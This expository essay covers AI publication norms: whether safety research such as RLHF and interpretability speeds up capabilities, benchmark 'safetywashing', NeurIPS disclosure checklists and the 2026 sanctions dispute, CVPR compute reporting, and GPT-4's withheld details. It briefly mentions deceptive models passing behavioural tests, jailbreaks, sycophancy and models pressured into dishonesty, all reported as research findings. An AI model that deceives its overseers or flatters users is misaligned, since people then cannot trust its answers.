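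Training with human feedback also made language models much more useful. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI used the approach in ChatGPT later that year, and ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the field.

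Anthropic argued in 2023 that RLHF still counted as safety research, because the company's later alignment methods would have been impossible without it and because developers invest more in alignment when it makes models more valuable. The second reason can also be used against Anthropic's position, since whatever makes alignment profitable also makes AI more profitable to build. The dispute depends on how soon companies would have found another way to make language models follow instructions, which nobody can test.

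### The 2023 debate on interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out which steps it uses to produce an answer. Anthropic hoped this would eventually allow something like a code review of a model. A deceptive model might pass every behavioural test by acting as an honest one would, and looking inside might be the only practical way to tell the two apart.

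The same understanding can help people design better networks. Anthropic's researchers found small circuits called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. These circuits seem to account for much of a language model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao, Saab and colleagues (2022) used a test based on induction heads to learn why a type of network that needs less computation did worse on language, then designed a new layer to close the gap. This is only one example, so it is weak evidence of how often interpretability helps capability research or how much that help matters.

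In *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous* (2023), Soares supported interpretability research but argued that researchers should keep their work private once they learned enough to improve the most advanced systems. By this argument, the risk grows as the research succeeds, because a tool that helps researchers understand how a model plans could also help them make it plan better.

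People who favoured publishing could answer that AI had advanced mainly through larger models, more data and trial and error, with little help from interpretability. A small field also needs recruits and critics. Beren argued that alignment requires a deep understanding of how networks represent things internally, and that many people building on one another's results are far more likely to reach that understanding than a few trusted insiders. He thought that because capability researchers are more numerous and already share freely, secrecy among safety researchers mostly slows safety research.

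*Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) concludes that the choice depends on how much a result helps alignment compared with capabilities. It recommends sharing work with high capability potential with a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. The proposal is sensible if researchers can estimate that potential in advance, but Soares had said MIRI could not do this for its own work.

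### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) tried to settle some of this argument by measurement. In *Safetywashing*, they asked whether benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure safety separately from general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of dozens of models on a set of capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge. To make the tests comparable, they standardised each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of spread). Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores on which the models differ most. That sum, the first principal component, gives each model a single capability score:

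capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Here each z is a standardised score on a test, each w is the weight the analysis assigns to that test, and the squares of the weights sum to 1. The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on a safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

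An invented example with five models and two capability tests shows the calculation.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −1.89 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 45 | −0.72 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 40 | −0.45 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 75 |
| E | 60 | 75 | 2.12 | 65 | 65 |

Maths has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model E's standardised maths score is (60 − 40) ÷ 14.1, or 1.41. Its standardised coding score is 1.58. With two positively correlated tests, the weights are always equal, at about 0.71 each. E's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.58), or 2.12. In this example, the single score captures 97 per cent of the variation in the two tests.

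Spearman's formula is 1 − 6S/[n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The truthfulness and capability rankings differ only in the order of C and D, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), S is 18 and the correlation is 0.1. A developer could raise the truthfulness score just by training a more capable model, but would probably need to do something else to improve resistance to jailbreaks.

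Ren and colleagues found that scores on several well-known safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. These included TruthfulQA (whether models repeat common misconceptions), ETHICS (moral judgments) and MT-Bench (quality of conversation). Tests of social bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and resistance to jailbreaks had weak or negative correlations with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were clearly more dangerous. How researchers score a test can matter as much as its subject. For example, only one of two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated strongly with capability.

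Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to report these correlations and focus on goals they could separate from general capability. By contrast, in its defence of RLHF, Anthropic values alignment methods partly because they also make models more useful.

A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is worthless. If more capable models give fewer false medical answers, users are safer, although the improvement may need no special safety effort. Random scores would have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety. The figures also depend on which models the researchers include. Developers often give their most capable models the most safety training, so capability and safety can rise together without either causing the other. Most importantly for publication rules, the method measures only benchmarks, so it can't show whether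 publishing a particular paper would speed up capability research. Publishing RLHF research, for example, could have done so regardless of how closely the tests used to evaluate RLHF correlated with capability.

Later work supports the distinction for at least one benchmark. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues separated honesty from accuracy by establishing what a model believed and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A truthfulness test that rewards factual knowledge would not have shown this difference. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent check of the 2024 results.

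### The costs of keeping research private

Private research loses outside error-checking. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, in a small team advised by Soares. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a published conversation with two other LessWrong members, he said that the team needed Soares's approval to pass on his ideas. Members could share their own ideas, but they had trouble telling which derived from his, so they tended to share nothing. Soares also withheld most of his thinking from the team because he considered it too close to capability research. When an outside researcher eventually looked at the project, he found enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had known about them. Kwa blamed the team's inexperience and poor communication with Soares as well as the secrecy.

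Secrecy also leads people to repeat work. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI held back a result, the more likely others were to spend time rediscovering it. Colleagues also told Beren about ideas they thought were dangerously powerful, but he recognised them as methods that had been in the literature for years, with mixed results. People who believe an idea is too dangerous to develop have little reason to test it or search the literature for it, so they don't learn that it is old or doesn't work.

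Nobody can properly credit a hidden result. A junior researcher whose work is kept private has nothing to show the next employer, and donors must take an organisation's word for its progress, as MIRI's did in 2019. But claiming to hold a dangerous secret can bring unearned status. Beren pointed out that colleagues cannot refute an idea they are not allowed to see, so people can exaggerate without consequences. Leaders can also escape criticism by saying that their reasons are too dangerous to explain.

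He would withhold a finding only if there was strong evidence that it substantially advanced capabilities, it worked on real systems at scale, the field did not already know it, and it had no particular value for safety. Under the last condition, researchers would publish RLHF and nearly all interpretability work however much they helped capabilities, so a reader who shares Soares's fears would reject the test.

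Kwa suggested instead that a team work in public until it began to produce impressive results and then go private, since he thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. Working in public early on would have brought his own project criticism when it most needed it. But the team would have to recognise when to stop publishing, and it could not take back the earlier papers that led to those results.

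## NeurIPS impact statements, the author checklist and preprints

A conference can set rules for everyone who wants a paper accepted, whereas MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic wrote rules for their own staff. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest and most influential in AI, has asked authors since 2020 to consider the harm their work might do. But it asks them to disclose information more than to withhold it, and its rules apply only to submitted work.

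### The 2020 statement and the 2021 checklist

NeurIPS first addressed the reliability of results. In 2019 it introduced a policy on submitting code, a challenge to reproduce published work, and a checklist on reproducibility (whether others can repeat the work and get the same result). In 2020 it addressed harm by setting up a process for ethics review and requiring authors to include a broader impact statement, a separate section on how their work might affect society. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

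The separate statement lasted one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the program chairs who ran that year's paper selection, explained why they had replaced it with a checklist. After reading a survey of the previous year's authors, following a workshop about the statements and talking to researchers, they concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it.

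The checklist that replaced the statement also covers reproducibility, limitations and research ethics. Authors may discuss negative effects anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now has to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to prioritize societal impacts in the extra space, though authors could use it for another experiment instead. This arrangement probably produces less empty text than a compulsory section did, but a serious discussion of harm now takes up space that authors could use for the results that get a paper accepted.

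NeurIPS has since relaxed one checklist rule and tightened another. In 2021 it told authors who had identified negative impacts that they "should" also discuss ways to reduce them, but in the 2026 version it says only that they "could". Authors whose papers were accepted in 2021 could leave the checklist out of the final paper, whereas NeurIPS now publishes the two together. It does not review submissions that lack a checklist.

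### What authors have to disclose

The 2026 checklist has 16 items. Authors answer each one "yes", "no" or "n/a" and may add a sentence or two of justification. Five items directly concern what researchers release.

| Item | What NeurIPS wants to know | What authors may still keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | How others could reproduce or verify the result | The code, and the weights of a new model if others can use it as a hosted service |
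| Data and code | Whether the paper comes with the data, code and exact commands for the main results | The data or code, for example because the code is proprietary |
| Computing resources | The type of processor, the memory, the running time, and the compute for each run and in total | Any of these figures, if the authors justify a "no" |
| Broader impacts | Whether the authors discussed harms to which the work leads directly | Remote harms that a general method might contribute to |
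| Safeguards | How the authors control the use of a released model with a high risk of misuse | The model itself, from people who do not meet the conditions for access |

The reproducibility item is the firmest of the five. NeurIPS requires "some reasonable avenue" for reproducing the work, though this need not include code. A paper on a new algorithm must describe it clearly, and a paper on a new language model must offer either access to the model or a way to rebuild it, such as instructions for assembling the training data. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 would probably have passed, since the company had published the method and several groups soon used it to rebuild the model.

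A company can also meet this requirement without disclosing how it built its model. NeurIPS lets a developer limit access to a closed model, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to check the results. Those users can test whether the published scores are right but cannot learn how the developer reached them, and they depend on the developer to keep the same version available.

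NeurIPS also asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments. Failed and preliminary runs can account for much of a project's compute, so a figure for the final run alone may lead other groups to underestimate how much they would need. Authors answer in their own words, which makes the figures hard to compare across papers. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, has a standard form for reporting compute.

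NeurIPS explains the broader-impacts item with two examples. Researchers who improve the quality of image or video generators might point out that people could use them to make deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or recordings of a person), but researchers who find a better general method for training neural networks do not need to mention that it would let people train deepfake generators faster. This distinction is practical, because almost any advance in machine learning could eventually contribute to some harm, and a list of remote possibilities would tell readers very little. But it also means that authors who publish at NeurIPS have no duty to discuss the main fear of the safety researchers at MIRI and Conjecture, who worried about general methods that bring powerful AI closer.

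The checklist's safeguards item comes closest to a rule about withholding. NeurIPS says that researchers who release a model with a high risk of misuse, such as a pretrained language model, should control how people use it, for example through usage guidelines or restricted access. It acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and asks authors for their best effort. Its suggestions for reducing harm include gated release (giving a model only to approved users), publishing defences alongside attacks, and monitoring for misuse.

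Authors who withhold a model's weights can present this as a safeguard or as protection of commercial property, and NeurIPS accepts both reasons. Reviewers see only the authors' explanation. An "n/a" answer on the checklist can be even less informative, because under the instructions it may mean that a question does not apply or that the information is not available.

### What a "no" costs

Answering "no" to a checklist question usually does not count against an author. NeurIPS tells authors that a justified "no" is perfectly acceptable, and one of its sample justifications is that error bars (ranges that show how uncertain a result is) would have taken too much computing. It tells reviewers to use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation and asks them to reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harm.

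This leniency makes sense because if admitting a danger lowered a paper's chances of acceptance, authors would have a motive to leave it out, and reviewers, who know the work less well, might not notice. But it also means that NeurIPS gets only as much disclosure as authors are willing to give. A company that has decided to keep its code or training costs secret can say so in one line and still have its paper accepted.

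NeurIPS is stricter about withholding a paper's main contribution. On the main track, reviewers may reject a paper for missing code if the code is central to it, as with a new benchmark. The reviewing guidelines for the separate evaluations and datasets track (NeurIPS, 2026) require code for any paper whose main contribution is software that others are meant to run, such as a testing toolkit. A more analytical paper that omits its code must explain why, and reviewers then judge whether they can assess its claims without the code.

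People who build tests therefore have a stronger duty to disclose than people who build models, even when the tests are safety research, such as measurements of dangerous abilities. This makes sense because a test that nobody else can run is of little use. Reviewers must normally be able to get a dataset without asking its authors personally, but the authors may restrict access to people with suitable credentials if they have an ethical or public-interest reason and an efficient procedure for granting access.

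Reviewers have limited time to compare 16 answers with a long paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 that gave part of this work to a language model, which checked 234 volunteered papers against the checklist. Authors who volunteer for an extra check are probably more careful than most. Software of this kind may flag a "yes" that nothing in the paper supports, but it cannot determine whether a reported computing figure is true or whether the authors thought of a harm and left it out.

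### Ethics review

Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers, a paper goes to ethics review only if a technical reviewer, or the area chair who supervises a group of papers, flags a possible violation of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. An ethics review committee then comments on the paper. The authors can read the comments and reply, and the technical reviewers and area chair consider the comments when making their decision.

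The guidelines for the evaluations track are more precise about when to flag a paper. Reviewers should do so if it appears to raise an issue under the code and they do not feel able to judge how serious the issue is or to suggest a remedy. For example, a reviewer who does not know the usual practice in the field might flag a dataset for testing child-safety protections that seems to lack proper access controls. If the problem and the remedy are clear, reviewers should simply write to the authors. This saves the ethics reviewers' time, but an overconfident reviewer can keep a paper from reaching them. In 2025 there were 641 ethics reviewers for 21,575 submissions, about one for every 34 papers, so they could hardly have read everything (NeurIPS, 2025).

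Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in what NeurIPS calls extreme cases, the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. Most of the Code of Ethics asks authors to consider and communicate risks, but it also contains a few prohibitions. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Authors who expose a security flaw must follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, a practice known in computer security as coordinated disclosure.

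NeurIPS can investigate a violation after the conference. It can withdraw a paper's status as a NeurIPS publication, inform the authors' employers and give the authors' names to related conferences. These are serious penalties for someone at the start of a career. Outsiders can't easily judge how often the chairs reject papers on ethical grounds, because the reviews of a rejected paper become public only if its authors choose to release them.

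### Preprints and company reports

None of these penalties removes a paper from the internet. In 2026, authors submitted their papers in May, reviewers began work on 29 May, and NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September. Authors who posted a preprint on arXiv when they submitted would have had it online for more than three and a half months before the chairs could reject the paper. Anyone interested in the method could have copied it in that time. Even after a rejection, the authors could leave the preprint online.

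NeurIPS allows preprints, including ones that name their authors. Authors must not label them as under review at NeurIPS, and the organisers may treat aggressive advertising of a submitted paper as a violation. Reviewers must not search for the preprint. These restrictions protect double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identity, and do not address whether a result is safe to spread.

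The conference's rules on priority even give researchers a reason to post early. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that it treated arXiv papers the same as formally published ones when deciding what counted as earlier work. The 2026 rule is the same, with a cut-off of 1 March, so reviewers should not reject a submission because of a comparison with something that appeared online after that date. A group that has a new result and suspects others are close to it can establish its claim with a preprint in about a day, while peer review takes months.

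arXiv's moderators will not usually stop such a preprint either, since they do not judge whether a result is dangerous, and arXiv's newer rules target machine-written papers. A conference's rejection can keep a computer-science paper off arXiv only if it is a review article or a position paper, because a journal or conference has to accept those first.

A conference can withhold recognition, which matters to researchers because an acceptance helps them get jobs and funding. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the papers submitted in 2025, about a quarter. Researchers who expect trouble with the ethics reviewers may choose a different project or build in safeguards from the start. Any such deterrent effect is hard to observe, because there is no record of the papers people decide not to write.

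NeurIPS has the least influence over the companies with the most capable models. They can announce a model in a report on their own website, reach far more people than a conference paper would, and answer none of the checklist's 16 questions. They also need a conference acceptance much less than a doctoral student does. NeurIPS mainly influences academics and industry researchers whose employers still let them publish, and has very little influence over a developer that has decided to say nothing about how it built its product.

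### The 2026 dispute over sanctioned institutions

In March 2026, a NeurIPS rule about who could submit papers caused an international dispute. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the conference had explicitly tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions for the first time.

The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, is based in California and must obey US law. It said in the handbook it released on 23 March that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to representatives of sanctioned organisations. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026), the handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. That tool covers more kinds of restriction than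 the law required NeurIPS to apply.

Readers who followed the link concluded that NeurIPS had excluded some of China's best-known technology companies. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named the chipmaker SMIC and the telecommunications company Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) added SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, and noted that the rule would also have applied to their collaborators. A university researcher with a co-author at one of these companies could therefore have been barred from submitting.

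Chinese scientific societies responded within two days. According to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, the China Computer Federation called on researchers on 25 March to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call on 26 March. Some researchers elsewhere joined in. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review for the conference although she had no connection with any listed institution.

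On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer accept applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It would redirect the money to Chinese conferences or to international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. Applicants for its own project grants could no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements, though the association would still recognise the academic influence of such papers if the relevant Chinese societies had evaluated them.

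NeurIPS apologised the same day. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said that the search tool covered far more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow and that it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations (NeurIPS, 2026). It changed the link and clarified the text.

The correction was narrower than the word "reversal" suggests. Under the corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS still refuses submissions from people and organizations on the US sanctions list of "Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons" (SDN), and from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with them. Global Times quoted nearly the same sentence from the original handbook. The important changes were to the linked list and the addition of an assurance that NeurIPS would consider institutions classed as "Non-SDN", meaning that they are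 not on the SDN list. The corrected page also wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

Scientific publishers have had some success in questioning such restrictions. In 2004 the sanctions office reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers could therefore go on reviewing and editing work from Iran, Cuba and Sudan. That case concerned whole countries, not named organisations, so it does not settle what NeurIPS may do. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have said whether it had asked for an exemption. Other researchers suggested moving the foundation out of the United States.

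The original rule would have done almost nothing to keep knowledge from anyone. It took no account of a paper's content, so it would have excluded a harmless proof from a listed company but allowed a hazardous method from an unlisted one. A listed company could still have put its papers online and read everyone else's, since NeurIPS papers are public. The exclusion would mainly have deprived Chinese researchers of recognition and NeurIPS of their papers and reviewing. Both losses would have been significant, because China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers presented at the 2025 conference, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

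The apology did not end the boycott. The Wire China reported in April that the China Association for Science and Technology had kept its position. One researcher at a Chinese university was still undecided about submitting, partly because his co-authors in different regions and companies had different constraints. A former NeurIPS area chair said many colleagues would stay away because a NeurIPS paper might now look "politically incorrect" in China and harm their careers. These few interviews are evidence of the mood before the May deadline, but not of how many people stayed away.

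Cooperation between the two countries had already been weakening for years. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI work by Chinese and American researchers peaked in 2019. The dispute gave Chinese institutions another reason to build up their own venues. According to the former area chair, national scientific bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences in the weeks after the apology to discuss making the conferences more competitive.

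## CVPR's compute reporting form

NeurIPS lets authors describe the computing resources they used in their own words. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading venue for research on software that interprets or generates images, tried a standard form for its 2026 meeting. It promised to keep individual answers confidential.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

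Researchers usually measure training compute, the total number of operations in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Chip makers use "FLOPS" to mean operations per second, so a figure in FLOPS may be a speed, which has to be multiplied by time to get the total.

Someone who knows what hardware a developer used can estimate the total from this formula:

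training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second that one chip can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, which is well below 1 because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Take eight chips with a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip most AI researchers use. If the eight run for 72 hours (259,200 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is:

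8 × 259,200 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Someone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can use a different formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 4.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, again about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. In the forward pass, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. CVPR used the same arithmetic in its instructions to authors, counting a multiplication and an addition as two FLOP and multiplying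 the forward pass's FLOP by three.

An outsider who knows both the hardware and the model can compare the two estimates, and a large gap suggests that a figure is wrong or missing. Someone who knows only the hardware has to guess the utilisation. In the example, guesses of 30 to 50 per cent give 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The parameter formula greatly underestimates the compute used by many image models, because they apply the same weights at every position in a picture. CVPR therefore recommended software that counts the operations in one forward pass. Authors multiply that count by three, by the number of training images, and by the number of times the model goes through them.

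### What CVPR asked authors to report

The idea of routinely reporting such costs is older than the form. In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers publish the "price tag" of developing, training and running their models. They were concerned about carbon emissions, and about students and researchers, particularly in emerging economies, who could no longer afford to take part. Roy Schwartz later became one of the five chairs of the committee behind the CVPR form (CVPR, *Main Conference Program*, 2026). CVPR's stated aims were similar to those of *Green AI*, and none concerned misuse or dangerous abilities.

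Researchers had been reporting their compute use unevenly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers on language processing. Only 49.6 per cent of them identified the GPU model, and only 38.5 per cent also gave the number of GPUs used. CVPR divided its form into five sections.

| Section | What authors report | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Types and numbers of processors, memory, storage, and the kind of infrastructure, such as a shared academic cluster or a cloud service | Yes |
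| 2. Task and compute | The scores of the authors' best model and its strongest competitor, the model's size, and the hours or FLOP for training and running it | No |
| 3. Further details | Total processor hours for the project, divided by stage, with start and end dates and the software used | No |
| 4. Training logs | Records from Weights & Biases, a service that tracks training runs, after the authors have removed personal information | No |
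| 5. Verification | Confirmation that the answers are accurate, and any comments | Yes |

Every author had to submit the form but could decline to answer. About three weeks before the November 2025 deadline, CVPR clarified that authors who could not or did not want to report their compute should explain why in the comments, giving lack of time, proprietary constraints, competition and institutional policy as possible reasons. The accompanying FAQ offered this choice only for the optional sections, but the clarification set no such limit. A company could reasonably have concluded that one sentence about competition was enough.

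Authors could answer every required question without revealing their training compute, because the hardware section does not cover how long the chips ran. Teams that used the same eight GPUs for 72 hours and for 30 days would give identical answers, although the longer run takes ten times as much computing. One completed form is public, in the supplementary files of a 2026 workshop paper by Lundqvist. It lists a single A100 on a shared academic cluster but no running time, model size or training data, so neither formula can be applied.

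CVPR used awards to encourage fuller answers. Authors who completed the first three sections and the verification could win recognition for efficiency, and those who also submitted good logs could win a transparency award. The main measure of efficiency was compute divided by percentage improvement over the strongest competitor. In CVPR's example, a method that takes 1,000 hours lowers an error score from 4.85 to 2.01, an improvement of about 58.6 per cent. It therefore takes about 17 hours per percentage point.

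This measure depends heavily on how authors express their results. Raising accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent is an improvement of about 1 per cent. If authors report the same result as a fall in errors from 2 to 1 per cent, the improvement is 50 per cent and the method looks 49 times as efficient. CVPR limited the problem by comparing only papers on similar tasks and letting the committee consider other criteria. But authors who wanted an efficiency award had a reason to leave out some of their compute hours, and without the optional logs the committee had little to check the reported hours against.

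### The cost of the final run and of the whole project

Section 2 covers only the computing needed to repeat the paper's main comparison. Section 3 covers everything the team ran, including failed attempts, so its total can be much larger. Suppose the team with eight chips had first run 20 trials at a tenth of full size and then two full runs that failed. The 20 trials together would add 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to the final run's 2.6 × 10²⁰, and the two failed runs would add another 5.2 × 10²⁰, so the project would have used five times as much computing as the run in the paper.

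A researcher who wants to reproduce the model needs the smaller figure, because the paper already explains which settings worked. A funder who wants to know the cost of finding a new method needs the larger one. Papers seldom provide it, and *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) notes that researchers rarely acknowledge the cost of failed experiments. NeurIPS asks authors whether a project used more computing than the paper reports, whereas CVPR asked for the hours of computing, the share spent on each stage and the number of settings tested. Competitors would also find those details useful, since they show how much searching a published method can save.

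### Confidentiality

CVPR kept the forms from reviewers and from the area chairs who decide on papers, and told authors that heavy use of computing would not count against them. CVPR's guidelines describe a Compute Reporting Committee completely separate from the review process, but according to its clarification, the program chairs, who manage that process, would see the data.

CVPR also promised to publish results only in aggregate and to delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. The conference ended on 7 June 2026, so CVPR is due to delete the links in early December.

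These promises make it easier to answer honestly. A student with one old GPU need not worry that reviewers will think the work too small, and a company can report a large project without telling competitors how much computing it used. But the public cannot learn from the results how much computing went into a particular system unless its developers publish their form. Without that form, nobody outside CVPR can check whether a winning method beat its competitors through a better idea or a much larger training run. Regulators could not use the published totals either, since laws with compute thresholds require a figure for a specific model.

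Deleting the links also limits what CVPR can learn. Citations take years to accumulate, and by then nobody will be able to compare them with the compute each paper used.

### Results from the first year

The program chairs promised to present highlights at the conference in June and to publish a full report afterwards. CVPR's website lists the release of a "Compute Report" by the CVPR 2026 program committee under 28 October, without a year. The year must be 2026, because the deadline for the forms had not yet passed in October 2025. This is almost certainly the full report the chairs promised.

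Two accounts of the conference report a few of the June findings secondhand. Machine Heart's *ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026* (2026) gives an average of 4 GPUs per researcher and 40 gigabytes of memory per project. CVPR collected one form per submission, so "per researcher" probably means per paper. Little can be learned about the largest users from an average. If all 16,092 submissions had reported their hardware, a single paper with 4,000 GPUs would have raised the average by only about a quarter of a GPU.

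Neither account gives the share of authors who answered or declined, or compares universities with companies. If well-equipped companies declined more often than universities, the true average is higher than 4. To compare institutions, CVPR would have to match the forms with the authors' affiliations, because the hardware section records the type of infrastructure, not the type of employer.

The other account, a conference attendee's blog post called *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), says that acceptance "correlated strongly" with a higher GPU count. It suggests that teams with more GPUs can run more experiments and are therefore more likely to find something that works. The post also says that almost all the award-winning papers involved companies. Machine Heart's list supports this, since four of the five papers honoured as the year's best had authors at Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia or Microsoft.

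The fifth came from four Chinese universities, including Guangdong University of Technology. An undergraduate there won a CVPR award using an old Titan graphics card, according to Leiphone's *CVPR 开幕式* (2026). The award shows that a team can produce outstanding work on modest hardware, but one case is not enough to estimate how much hardware helps on average.

"Strongly" is hard to interpret without a number. Among 16,092 papers, a correlation of just 0.02 would be statistically significant by the usual test, although it would account for only 0.04 per cent of the variation in acceptance. The correlation at CVPR may be far larger.

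Even a large correlation would not prove that more GPUs get papers accepted. The forms were due before CVPR made its decisions, so acceptance cannot have changed the answers. But well-funded groups also tend to have experienced staff, engineers and better data, which could explain the correlation. In the following invented example, GPU count makes no difference to acceptance within either kind of team.

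| | Accepted, with 8 or more GPUs | Accepted, with fewer than 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Company teams | 64 of 160 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| University teams | 32 of 160 (20%) | 128 of 640 (20%) |
| All teams | 96 of 320 (30%) | 144 of 680 (21%) |

In the example, papers that used more GPUs are accepted more often overall only because company teams have a higher acceptance rate and use 8 or more GPUs for 80 per cent of their papers, against 20 per cent for university teams. A paper's subject could have a similar effect. Video generation needs more computing than many other tasks, so if reviewers also favoured it that year, papers that used more GPUs would be accepted more often.

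The blogger's explanation is plausible, but the number of GPUs is a poor test of it. A team with four GPUs and six months can run more experiments than a team with 16 GPUs and one month. The total hours and the number of settings tested would be better evidence, but the form made reporting them optional.

Earlier research does not settle whether more compute improves a paper's chance of acceptance. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* cites an analysis of submissions to ICLR, another AI conference, from 2017 to 2022, in which review scores correlated mainly with how novel and clear the reviewers found a paper. But extra experiments may be what makes a new idea convincing to reviewers. The paper also concludes from its own data that more GPUs do not inherently lead to greater research impact, but a paper's influence after publication is different from its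 chance of acceptance.

The cause matters because CVPR hoped that a strong relationship would support government programmes to give poorer institutions more computing. If the advantage comes mostly from experienced staff, more chips alone would help those institutions less than the correlation suggests. CVPR could investigate by comparing papers on similar tasks from similar institutions, but it would have to match the forms to the papers before deleting the links between them.

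## GPT-4's technical report and the disclosure laws that followed

In March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in a report it published itself rather than through a conference such as CVPR. It left out nearly everything about how it had built the model, although it had described GPT-3 in detail three years earlier. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since required developers to disclose more, but much of this information goes only to regulators.

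### What OpenAI disclosed in 2020 and withheld in 2023

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported the size and layout of eight versions of GPT-3, the training settings and each dataset's share of the training mix. They also admitted that a bug in their filter had left some test material in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

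OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains few details about how the model was built. OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard network design for language models, and that it had fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

| Detail | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers | 96 | Withheld |
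| Training text | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Data sources | Five datasets, with the share of each | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training settings | Batch size and learning rate for each version | Withheld |
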